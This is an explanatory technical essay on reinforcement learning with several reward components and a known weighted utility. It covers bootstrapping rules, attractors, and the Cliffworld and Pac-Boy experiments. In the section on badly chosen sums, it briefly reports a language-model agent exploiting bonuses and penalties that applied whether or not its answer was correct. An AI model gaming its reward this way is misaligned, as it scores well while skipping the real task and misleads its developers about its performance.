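# Learning with separate reward components when the scalar utility is already known

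## The problem: several rewards and a known way to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model. After each action, the situation changes and the agent receives a reward that rates what happened. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward in the long run.

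That single number is often a sum of several. In Lunar Lander, a common test problem in which an agent must land a small spacecraft on a pad, the reward has nine parts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists them: a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, separate penalties for firing the main engine and the side engines, and smaller terms for staying upright, nearing the centre of the pad, moving slowly, touching the ground with the left leg, and touching it with the right. The simulator computes all nine but by default passes only their total to the agent. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives task progress, control cost and smoothness as typical parts of the reward in control tasks. Developers of language-model agents combine rewards in much the same way. The reward in *What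 Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training such agents, starts with the correctness of the answer, adds a weighted bonus for grounding (support for the answer in what the agent's tools returned), and subtracts weighted penalties for cost, redundancy and actions taken.

In cases like these, someone sets the weights before training begins. The separate signals are called *reward components*, and the rule that combines them into one number is a *known utility*. Adding up the components immediately gives an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, for which standard algorithms have existed for decades. Some researchers instead keep the components apart, learn a prediction for each, and combine the predictions only when the agent chooses an action, although the benefit of doing this is not obvious.

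### The standard decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

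The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours reaching a goal sooner. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps, which is worth about 0.86 at the start when γ = 0.99. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. An agent that knows an optimal policy's action values can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in each state.

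Agents usually have to estimate these values from experience, and most do it by *bootstrapping*: they update one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s' and there takes action a'. The algorithm Sarsa makes the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ],

where η is a small step size. Q-learning replaces Q(s',a') with the largest value available in s', max Q(s',·), whatever the agent does next. Sarsa is therefore *on-policy*: it learns the value of the behaviour that the agent is following, exploratory moves included. Q-learning is *off-policy*, since it learns about the best behaviour while the agent follows some other. When a table holds one entry per state and action, both converge to the optimal values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes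 shrink suitably and, for Sarsa, exploration fades away.

Tables are impractical for large problems. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, so that experience in one state changes the estimates for similar states. Combining function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make the estimates diverge. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic). It makes an action more likely when its *advantage* is positive, meaning that the action turned out better than the critic's estimate.

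### Several rewards and a utility function

With several components, the reward at each step is a vector of d numbers, and so are the return and the value of a policy. If one policy delivers more parcels and another burns less fuel, the vectors alone don't determine which policy is better. The utility function u makes them comparable by mapping each vector to one number, which is called *scalarisation*. A linear utility is a weighted sum, u(v) = w_1 v_1 + … + w_d v_d. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case with one component and a utility that leaves it unchanged.

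Most of the case for multi-objective reinforcement learning, the field that studies vector rewards, rests on not knowing u. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes three scenarios. In the unknown-weights scenario, the weights become known only after planning. For example, a transport authority might trade commuting time against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. In the decision-support scenario, nobody can write the utility down, so the algorithm offers a set of policies for people to choose from. In the known-weights scenario, the utility is known from the start, and the algorithm has to return just one policy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) renames this last case the known utility function scenario and adds three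 more, all with user preferences that are uncertain or changing.

According to both works, scalarising can make the problem intractable even when the utility is known. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a utility that penalises distance from a target of (3, 3), mainly in whichever component is furthest off. If an agent receives (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, without discounting, the total is (3, 3), which has a utility of 0. Applying the same utility to each step and adding the results gives −3.03. Sarsa, Q-learning and related methods rely on the utility of the total being equal to the sum of the utilities of the steps. A designer can restore this equality by adding the reward history to the state, but the number of states may then explode.

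Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, state that single-objective methods suffice when a function captures the user's exact preferences, that function is known in advance, and applying it leaves a tractable problem. A known weighted sum meets all three conditions.

Hayes and colleagues also give five objections to engineering a single scalar reward: tuning it is a semi-blind manual process, engineers end up making trade-offs that belong to the people affected, explainability suffers, some kinds of preference can't be expressed, and preferences change. The objections about tuning, who decides, and changing preferences no longer apply once the right utility is known and fixed. The objection about kinds of preference applies only if the utility is nonlinear, so for a known weighted sum, only the loss of explainability remains.

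### Why a weighted sum makes the components redundant

Let the reward be R(s,a) = Σ w_i R_i(s,a), with fixed weights w_i and a finite number of components. Define the *component value* Q_i^π(s,a) as the expected discounted total of component i alone when the agent takes a in s and then follows π. For any fixed policy π,

Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_i w_i E[ Σ_t γ^t R_i(s_t,a_t) ]

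= Σ_i w_i Q_i^π(s,a).

The second line swaps the order of the two sums and uses the linearity of expectation. MacGlashan and colleagues give the same proof. The weighted sum on the right is the *composite value*. The identity is exact, but only if every component value refers to the same policy and discount factor.

For example, a delivery robot starts at a depot and can either cross a field or take the road. Crossing the field earns 5 delivery points, burns 1 unit of fuel and ends the trip. Taking the road earns no points at first and burns 2 units of fuel, and the robot then chooses a speed. Driving slowly earns 8 points and burns 1 more unit, while driving fast earns 10 points and burns 6 more. Delivery has weight 1, fuel (counted as a negative reward) has weight 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

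If the designer sums the rewards first, the road gives −1, slow driving 7.5, fast driving 7 and the field 4.5. Slow driving is better than fast, so the road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 5.75, which is more than the field. If the designer keeps the components separate, the policy "road, then slow" has a delivery value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 at the depot and a fuel value of −2 − 0.9 × 1 = −2.9. Their weighted sum is 7.2 − 0.5 × 2.9 = 5.75, the same as before.

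| Policy | Delivery value | Fuel value | Weighted sum of the two | Value if rewards are summed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, then slow | 7.2 | −2.9 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Road, then fast | 9.0 | −7.4 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| Field | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The last two columns agree in every row, and the identity implies that they would agree for every policy in every MDP. Both procedures therefore rank all policies the same way and have the same optimal policies. The component columns also show that an agent rewarded only for deliveries would drive fast and one rewarded only for saving fuel would cross the field, but this doesn't change which policy is best under the given weights.

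The redundancy can extend to the course of learning. Take Sarsa with one table per component, all starting at zero, and update each table with its own reward and the same step size. Multiply each update by its weight and add them up:

Σ w_i Q_i(s,a) ← Σ w_i Q_i(s,a) + η [ Σ w_i r_i + γ Σ w_i Q_i(s',a') − Σ w_i Q_i(s,a) ].

This is the ordinary Sarsa update on the summed reward. Given the same random numbers, an agent with nine tables would make the same choices at every step as an agent with one, but it would use nine times the memory.

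A weighted sum can still capture nonlinear effects, since each component may itself be a nonlinear function of the state. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a car collision, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact but the risks from separate impacts can simply be added. A designer can put this nonlinearity in the collision component and keep the utility linear. They also note that under a linear utility the same policy is optimal whether one applies the utility to each step, to each episode's total or to the average over episodes.

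Learning rewards separately does not fix a badly chosen sum either. In *What Broke & Why*, the bonuses and penalties applied whether or not the answer was correct, and the model exploited this. Learning a separate value for each term and adding the values with the same weights would have left the incentive unchanged, because the fault was in the utility.

Specialists in multi-objective learning accept this. Roijers and colleagues write that with known weights and a linear utility, having several objectives "poses no difficulties", and that standard methods such as Q-learning apply directly. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) likewise treats the fixed-weight case as equivalent to standard reinforcement learning on the summed reward. The default, then, should be to add the components up and learn one value. Learning several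 values adds prediction problems, so it needs a justification.

### Three replies

Roijers and colleagues found, oddly, that multi-objective researchers had most often studied the setting that needs no special methods. The usual justification was *easier learning*. The identity holds for true values, but agents work with estimates. With function approximation, several simple functions may be easier to estimate than their sum. A fuel predictor, for instance, can leave out state variables that don't affect fuel. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, applies this idea to actions. Each component's value estimate receives only the parts of the action that affect that component, which keeps it from learning spurious correlations. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, known for its results on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, also rests on a claim of easier learning. In both the fuel predictor and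 SLAC, the benefit comes largely from knowing which inputs are irrelevant to each component. Splitting the reward makes that knowledge usable, but an experiment that introduces both at once cannot show how much the split contributes by itself.

*Explanation* is a different kind of benefit because it does not require the agent to perform better. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has broken a vase by running into it, and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent with one scalar value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with component values could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the chance of breaking the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then locate the error. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, which is a mistake in a component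 value, or the estimate may have been right and the utility gave too much weight to a harmless bump. This is an advantage over a single scalar, but a limited argument for decomposed control. Because the identity holds for any fixed policy, an engineer could train the robot on the summed reward and learn the component values only to explain its choices.

The case for separate components is strongest when the known utility is nonlinear, because the proof above then fails at its first step. The agent may have to consider how much reward it has already accumulated in each component, which it can't recover from a running total of scalar rewards. Vamplew and colleagues note that bootstrapping methods may need a state that includes the rewards received so far. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), some algorithms use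 these accumulated rewards each time they select an action, even in a deterministic environment, so the agent must keep receiving its reward vector after training. With a nonlinear utility, it also matters whether the designer applies the utility to each episode's total and then averages the results (expected scalarised returns) or averages the totals first and then applies the utility (scalarised expected returns), since the two can favour different policies.

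## Which future action each component's value should assume

A weighted sum of component values equals the ordinary value only when all the component values refer to the same policy. An agent that is still learning has no settled policy, and each update bootstraps from an estimate for the next state, so the algorithm has to assume which action the agent will take there. The best action for earning delivery points may be a poor one for saving fuel. If the algorithm assumes the best action for each component separately, it adds up the values of several policies, although the agent can follow only one.

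### Four updates for one component

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the rewards r_1, …, r_d and lands in s'. Four common methods all update component i in the form

Q_i(s,a) ← Q_i(s,a) + η [ r_i + γ B_i − Q_i(s,a) ],

and differ only in B_i, the value they assign to the next state:

- Local bootstrapping: B_i = max Q_i(s',·), the value of the action that is best for component i.
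- Global bootstrapping: B_i = Q_i(s',a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the largest weighted sum Σ_j w_j Q_j(s',·).
- Sarsa: B_i = Q_i(s',a'), where a' is the action that the agent actually takes next.
- Random action: B_i is the plain average of Q_i(s',·) over all available actions.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call the local, global and random rules egocentric, empathic and agnostic planning. Expected Sarsa is a smoother variant of Sarsa that replaces the value of the sampled next action with an average over possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this variant for component values and stresses that the probabilities must come from the global policy. If the agent is *ε-greedy*, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise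 the highest-valued action, which must be chosen by composite value.

The delivery robot example shows how the rules differ. The robot chooses between the field and the road, and then between slow and fast driving. The table gives the values that each rule eventually assigns to taking the road. The Sarsa row assumes an ε of 0.1.

| Assumed next action | Delivery value | Fuel value | Weighted sum |
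|---|---|---|---|
| Best for that component (local) | 9.00 | −2.90 | 7.55 |
| Best for the weighted sum (global) | 7.20 | −2.90 | 5.75 |
| Action actually taken (Sarsa) | 7.29 | −3.13 | 5.73 |
| Random | 8.10 | −5.15 | 5.53 |

The correct value is 5.75. Local bootstrapping combines the delivery points of fast driving with the fuel use of slow driving, which no policy can achieve. The error is harmless here because all four rules still rank the road above the field, which is worth 4.5. But if crossing the field earned 7 points instead of 5, the field would be worth 6.5 and would be the best choice. The other three rules would then pick the field, while local bootstrapping would still send the robot down the road because it values the road at 7.55. The robot would then drive slowly and get 5.75.

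### Why Sarsa suits components and Q-learning does not

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Every subagent sends its values for all available actions to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns by Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if each uses Q-learning on its own reward (local bootstrapping). They called this fault an "illusion of control", according to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

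Sprague and Ballard (2003) presented a similar algorithm, GM-Sarsa(0), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* to find approximate solutions to problems with several goals. In a companion paper, *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, they applied the same approach to a simulated pedestrian. The pedestrian earns 1 unit of reward for each step on the sidewalk, 4 for each step without a collision and 2 for each piece of litter collected. Each goal has its own value function, but the pedestrian must choose a single action for all three: turn left, turn right or go straight.

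*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) treats the two algorithms as equivalent and explains why both groups preferred Sarsa. Q-learning evaluates each component as if the agent will always take that component's best action afterwards, but the arbitrator often chooses a different one. Sarsa uses the action the arbitrator chose, so each component's value is based on what the agent actually does. *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2010) gives the same reason, that when modules share a body, the agent may not take the action a given module recommends.

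If ε stays fixed, Sarsa doesn't reach the optimal values, so the table shows 5.73 instead of 5.75. Later papers differ on which future action Russell and Zimdars's update uses. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* describes an on-policy update that follows the arbitrator's policy, whereas *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a Sarsa-like update that uses the action with the highest arbitrator value, which would be global bootstrapping. The two updates are the same when the agent doesn't explore.

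### Swapping the maximum and the sum

The overestimate under local bootstrapping follows from an inequality. If no weight is negative,

Σ_i w_i max Q_i(s',·) ≥ max Σ_i w_i Q_i(s',·).

For any action b, each component's maximum on the left is at least Q_i(s',b), so the left side is at least Σ_i w_i Q_i(s',b). In particular, this holds for the b that maximises the sum. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every positively weighted component.

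Write Q_Σ for the weighted sum of the component values after local bootstrapping has converged, and r for the weighted sum of the rewards. Then

Q_Σ(s,a) = E[ r + γ Σ_i w_i max Q_i(s',·) ] ≥ E[ r + γ max Q_Σ(s',·) ].

This inequality implies that Q_Σ is never below the optimal value function Q\*, which is the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation, the same expression with an equals sign. Each local value is the highest return possible for its component under any policy, so the sum of these values is at least as large as the highest total return that a single policy can reach.

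Ordinary Q-learning also overestimates values, but for a better-known reason, which is that the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. That error shrinks as the estimates improve, but the error from swapping the maximum and the sum remains even when every component value is exact. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues write in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) that the resulting policy can perform arbitrarily poorly however long the agent trains.

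The condition on the weights matters in practice because a designer could record fuel as a positive amount burned and give it a weight of −0.5. This wouldn't affect global bootstrapping, which picks the future action using only the weighted sum. Local bootstrapping, however, would learn the value of burning as much fuel as possible, so it requires penalties to be recorded as negative rewards.

The overestimate can change the agent's choices because its size differs between actions. It is largest for actions that postpone a conflict between components, because each component's value is still calculated as if the conflict will be resolved in that component's favor, whereas settling the conflict removes this source of overestimation.

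### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a single decision, in which an agent can pursue goal 1, pursue goal 2 or wait. Reaching either goal earns its reward, r_1 or r_2, and ends the episode. Under local bootstrapping, the value of waiting is γ r_1 for component 1 and γ r_2 for component 2, because the best next step for each component is to pursue its own goal.

With r_1 = r_2 = 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting is worth at most 0.9, since the agent can reach only one of the goals afterwards. But it appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while either goal is worth 1, so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison at every step and never collects anything. This happens whenever γ(r_1 + r_2) is larger than both r_1 and r_2, which for equal rewards means any γ above 0.5. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose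 between food and water. They point out that tossing a coin would save the donkey, because its options are equally good, but wouldn't help the agent, which strictly prefers waiting.

They define an *attractor* as a state x in which

max Σ_i w_i Q_i(x,·) < γ Σ_i w_i max Q_i(x,·),

where the Q_i are the local values. The left side is the composite value of the best available action, and the right side is what a free one-step pause would appear to be worth. The agent doesn't need an actual waiting action to get stuck. It can also wander indefinitely through a set of similar states without ever reaching a goal. Conversely, if no action keeps the agent in the attractor, it moves on, though not necessarily in the right direction.

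Their second example involves movement. An agent stands against a wall to the south, with a fruit worth 1 point two moves away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. The local values are:

- Bump into the wall: all three fruits are still two moves away after the wasted turn, so the value is 3γ² = 3 × 0.81 = 2.43.
- Move towards a fruit: one fruit is now one move away and the others three, so the value is γ + 2γ³ = 0.9 + 1.458 = 2.358.

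The agent prefers the wall and keeps bumping into it forever. If the grid is open and the fruits lie in straight lines from the agent, a sensible route collects them on the second, sixth and tenth moves. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. Bumping into the wall first reduces that to 1.69. Both local values are too high, but the wall's is overestimated by more, which reverses the ranking. The agent prefers the wall when 3γ² > γ + 2γ³, which holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1.

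A low enough discount factor therefore prevents the problem. For deterministic tasks with non-negative rewards in which the agent can undo every action with another, Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if

γ ≤ 1 / (|A| − 1),

where |A| is the number of actions. Their proof groups the components by the action that each would prefer. The agent can always take the action preferred by the group with the largest total value. For the other groups, this costs at most two turns, one to take the action and one to undo it, so their values shrink by no more than a factor of γ². Comparing this with a pause, which multiplies every group's value by γ, shows that the action is at least as good if the largest group's value is at least γ times the combined value of the others. There are at most |A| − 1 other groups, none larger than the largest, which gives the bound.

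With four directions of movement, the bound is 1/3. Laroche and colleagues relax it to 1/(|A| − 2), or 1/2, when the aim is only to keep the agent from getting stuck. To get stuck, the agent needs an action that keeps it in place, such as walking into a wall, which leaves only three directions where goals can lie. The relaxed bound matches the threshold in the three-fruit example.

Some tasks have no attractors at any discount factor. Laroche and colleagues call a component *progressive* if no action is worse for it than losing a turn, and they prove that attractors can't occur when every component is progressive. They suggest that resource scheduling can meet this condition, with each component tracking the progress of one job. Navigation doesn't meet it, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Tasks in which an episode can end with some goals unfinished don't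 meet it either. Even without attractors, local bootstrapping guarantees that the agent keeps making progress but not that it acts optimally.

### Decomposed Q-learning

Global bootstrapping removes the fault at its source and, unlike Sarsa, does not mix exploratory moves into the values. Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted accurate component values in order to explain an agent's choices. They adapted an algorithm from earlier work on cooperating agents and called it decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. After each step, it does the following:

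1. Add up the component values for every action in the next state s', and find the action a⁺ with the largest total.
2. Move each component value Q_i(s,a) towards r_i + γ Q_i(s',a⁺), using the same a⁺ for all components.

They use unit weights, which is no restriction because a designer can multiply each reward by its weight beforehand. To explain why the agent rejected an action, they needed accurate values for actions it rarely takes. Learning those values requires a lot of exploration, so Sarsa with a very small ε would not have suited this purpose.

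Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the values are stored in tables, each component's value converges with probability 1 to its correct value under the optimal policy, so their sum converges to the optimal value. They assume the usual conditions for Q-learning, which require step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum.

The sum is the easy part of the proof because the standard argument for Q-learning covers it. That argument relies on each update being a contraction, a mapping that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The component updates are not contractions early in learning, because a⁺ can switch actions and abruptly change a component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that they become contractions after a finite number of updates, with the correct component values as the fixed point. The result is easiest to interpret when the optimal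 action is unique. If two optimal policies divide the same total differently between the components, no single set of component values is correct.

Laroche and colleagues also prove that global bootstrapping leads to the optimal policy if every component has access to the full state. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues learn the joint probability distribution of the component returns instead of their averages. They show that the expected total converges to the ordinary optimal value when the exact update is applied repeatedly with the globally best next action.

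Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three of the rules on two tasks. They used neural-network versions of drQ and Sarsa, and the Hybrid Reward Architecture's update for local bootstrapping. All agents used a discount factor of 0.99, far above the values guaranteed to rule out attractors.

Cliffworld is a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The rewards are −10 for a cliff, −20 for the monster, 10 for gold, 1 for the upper treasure and 15 for the lower treasure. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. Each of the four reward types had its own linear network that took only the agent's position as input, so the networks worked much like tables. Over five training runs, drQ and Sarsa learned the optimal policy, which goes around the cliffs to reach the lower treasure, but local bootstrapping failed to learn it.

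The failed agent walked to the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against the wall until the episode ran out, which is an example of an attractor. Moving up would have collected the treasure but ended the episode, reducing the gold component's value to zero. Pushing against the wall delayed the treasure by one step, which reduced its value by 1%, or no more than 0.15 points, while the gold component's value still assumed that the agent would collect the gold. Because an exact solution of Cliffworld is easy to compute, Juozapaitis and colleagues could also check the component values. Those from drQ and Sarsa ended up almost exactly right for the policies being followed, while those from local bootstrapping were far off.

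In Lunar Lander, drQ and Sarsa learned to land consistently, but the policy from local bootstrapping grew steadily worse during training, and its lander either flew out of the frame or toppled over. The component values showed that it left the engines off just before a crash to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues blame the independent optimisation of each component, but they also found that some components that can only be negative had huge positive values. They traced these to the Adam optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that bootstrapping then amplified. Lunar Lander is therefore less clear evidence about the choice of next action than Cliffworld, where the agent's behaviour matches the theory step by step.

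### Pac-Boy and the discount factor

Local bootstrapping can still work well. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) acknowledges that summing separately optimised values isn't optimal, but notes that decomposing rewards has worked well in practice. A comparison by Laroche and colleagues suggests when good results are likely.

The test game, Pac-Boy, is a simplified Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions. Each position except the starting one contains a fruit with probability 0.5, and two ghosts move at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. There are about 10²⁸ states, too many for a table.

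Splitting the reward makes each component small enough to store its values in a table. Laroche and colleagues gave each fruit position its own component, which receives only the player's position and therefore needs 76 states. Each ghost has a component that receives the positions of the player and that ghost, which needs 76² = 5,776 states. They compared four decomposed agents with two agents that learned a single value. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural-network version of Q-learning, which received an image of the maze. The other used linear Q-learning and received all the components' inputs joined into one list of 17,252 binary features. Training lasted a million steps. A perfect player would average at most 37.5 points.

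| Agent | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local bootstrapping | 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning; stood still in the centre |
| Local bootstrapping | 0.4 | Near-optimal; trained slightly faster than global |
| Global bootstrapping | 0.9 | Near-optimal, but had trouble finishing the last fruits |
| Random next action | 0.9 | Fairly good, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| DQN | – | Far from optimal; ghosts sometimes caught it |

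With a discount factor of 0.9, local bootstrapping produced an attractor. Pac-Boy walked to the middle of the maze, stayed there until a ghost came close, and then dodged it perfectly. With 0.4, local bootstrapping matched global bootstrapping and finished games about 20 turns sooner. That value is above the strict bound of 1/3 but below the relaxed bound of 1/2. The theorem covers only the fruit, because the penalties for touching ghosts violate its condition that rewards are non-negative.

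The random rule has no attractors either, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which is not generally true of maximums. But the rule is too cautious. It values each state as if the player were about to move at random, so a corridor near a ghost seems far more dangerous than it is to a competent player. Laroche and colleagues note that such an agent would refuse to cross a bridge.

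A low discount factor works in Pac-Boy for reasons specific to the game. Finding the shortest route through all the fruit is a version of the travelling salesman problem, but heading for the nearest fruit comes close to the best route. Avoiding a ghost also requires looking only a few moves ahead. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 looks little further ahead than that, since it values a fruit six moves away at 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, compared with 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9.

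To test this limitation, Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every component's reward at every turn. The noise averaged zero, so it did not change the true values. Global bootstrapping did better than local bootstrapping, even when its noise had 100 times the variance of the noise used with local bootstrapping. The smaller noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The short-sighted agent valued a fruit six moves away at about the same amount, so it could no longer reliably detect distant fruit. Laroche and colleagues expect similar trouble when transitions are random or when components rely on approximate states. Lowering the discount factor removes the attractors by changing the problem that the agent solves, and a designer who has already fixed a utility may not be free to do that.

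### Components that see only part of the state

Global bootstrapping worked in Pac-Boy even though its optimality proof did not apply there. The proof requires every component to receive the full state, and the fruit components received only the player's position.

The globally best next action depends on everything that matters to any component. Suppose the player stands beside a fruit. The best action is to eat it if the way is clear and to retreat if a ghost is near. A fruit component receives the same input in both situations, so its estimate becomes an average over all the times the player stood there, which is too low when the way is clear and too high when a ghost is near. The average also depends on how often the agent meets each situation, and this changes as the other components learn. The components' learning targets therefore keep changing, and the sum of their estimates no longer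 satisfies the Bellman optimality equation.

Local bootstrapping and the random rule avoid this difficulty because a component can compute its assumed next action, or the average over actions, from its own input. If the current input is enough to predict the next input after each action, the component faces an ordinary decision problem and its values converge. According to Laroche and colleagues, the local and random rules are sure to converge but may converge to something bad. Global bootstrapping targets the right answer but may not converge, although they never saw it fail to do so in their experiments.

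Sarsa has the same weakness as global bootstrapping. Laroche and colleagues criticise Sprague and Ballard for not addressing it and describe Russell and Zimdars's analysis as limited to components that see the full state. Russell and Zimdars say that components can use much smaller state and action spaces in some cases. According to Rothkopf and Ballard, a sum of smaller value functions is exact if each module has its own state variables, reward and action, and none of these affects the other modules. Then the modules' best actions never conflict, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima and local bootstrapping is also correct. A single body that must carry out one shared action violates these conditions, which is why Sprague and Ballard say their pedestrian's composite value only approximately equals the sum.

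### When splitting the reward changes nothing

If all the components do see the same inputs, global bootstrapping is safe, but it may also be pointless. The weighted Sarsa updates of separate tables add up to ordinary Sarsa, and global bootstrapping has the same relation to ordinary Q-learning. The only new step concerns the next-state term. Because a⁺ is, by definition, the action that maximises the sum,

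Σ_i w_i Q_i(s',a⁺) = max Σ_i w_i Q_i(s',·),

which is the term that ordinary Q-learning would use for the summed reward.

The same is true of linear function approximation with shared features. Let Q_i(s,a) = θ_i · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a list of features that all components use and θ_i is component i's list of parameters. The update is θ_i ← θ_i + η δ_i φ(s,a), where δ_i = r_i + γ Q_i(s',a⁺) − Q_i(s,a) is the component's error. The weighted sum of the parameters, θ = Σ_i w_i θ_i, changes by η (Σ_i w_i δ_i) φ(s,a), which is the ordinary update. The agent therefore makes the same choices with or without the split, given the same initial composite value, step size and random numbers. If a single-value learner diverges, so does the composite value. The same holds for Sarsa and the random rule, because they also use one next action, or one average over actions, for all components.

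Any gain in learning must therefore come from breaking one of these conditions. In the Pac-Boy experiment, the components did not all use the same features. Linear Q-learning received the same 17,252 features as the decomposed agents, but it used one error to adjust the parameters of every active feature. When Pac-Boy ate a fruit, the parameters for the ghosts and all the other fruits also changed. In the decomposed agents, the reward for a fruit changed only that fruit's table. As with the fuel predictor, the benefit came from knowing which inputs matter to which reward.

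Smaller inputs can also reduce the number of states each component has to learn. Simpkins and Isbell use a 5 × 5 grid in which a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. The positions of all three give 25³ = 15,625 states, whereas a food component and a wolf component need only 25² = 625 each. According to Simpkins and Isbell, Sprague and Ballard found that GM-Sarsa outperformed a single learner on this kind of problem, but its components also had far fewer states to learn.

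A different target can help even when the inputs stay the same. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits by training networks directly on correct values for 1,000 states. The optimal return is hard to fit because it depends on the best order in which to visit the fruits. The local target ignores the order and adds up γ raised to the distance of each fruit. The optimal return led to much better behaviour when the values were perfect, but the local target did better with networks trained on so few examples, even when the network predicted only the sum and had no separate outputs. That part of the gain came from solving an easier, slightly wrong problem. The local target's performance fell sharply when γ approached 1 and attractors appeared.

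In the same experiment, giving the network one output per fruit position sped up training further, although the inputs and the underlying values were the same. The equivalence for linear features doesn't rule this out, because the hidden layers of a neural network learn their own features. Suppose two equally weighted components have errors of +1 and −1. A network that predicts only the total has an error of 0 and learns nothing from that step. A network with a head for each component corrects both errors, which also changes the layers that the heads share. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that separate outputs can help by themselves, but it comes from a small supervised task rather than an agent learning by trial and error.

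Finally, the components may differ in scale or step size. Multiplying a reward by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 does not change the composite value in a table or a linear model that starts at zero. In a neural network, it changes how strongly that component's errors affect the shared layers. If the designer rescales the reward but not the weight, the agent optimises a different utility. Simpkins and Isbell did this deliberately, multiplying the wolf component's rewards by 10 to imitate a module written by another programmer, and GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score. They solved the problem by training an arbitrator with its own reward to choose which module to follow. A designer who knows the utility can more simply undo any rescaling before adding the component values.

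## Splitting the value function when the state has many variables

In Pac-Boy, splitting the reward helped because each component could ignore most of the state. Whether this is safe depends on how the parts of the state affect one another. Researchers have studied this question since the 1990s using *factored MDPs*, which describe each state as a list of variables, each of which depends directly on only a few others.

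Ten true-or-false variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so a table of state values needs 1,024 entries. If the value function were a sum of ten functions of two variables each, ten tables of four entries would be enough, or 40 entries in total. With 30 variables and 30 such functions, the split would reduce more than a billion entries to 120.

### Recording which variables matter

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of an administrator who maintains a computer network. Each computer either works or has failed. At each step, every working computer earns a reward, and the administrator can reboot one computer or do nothing. In one version, the computers form a ring, and a failed computer makes the next one more likely to fail.

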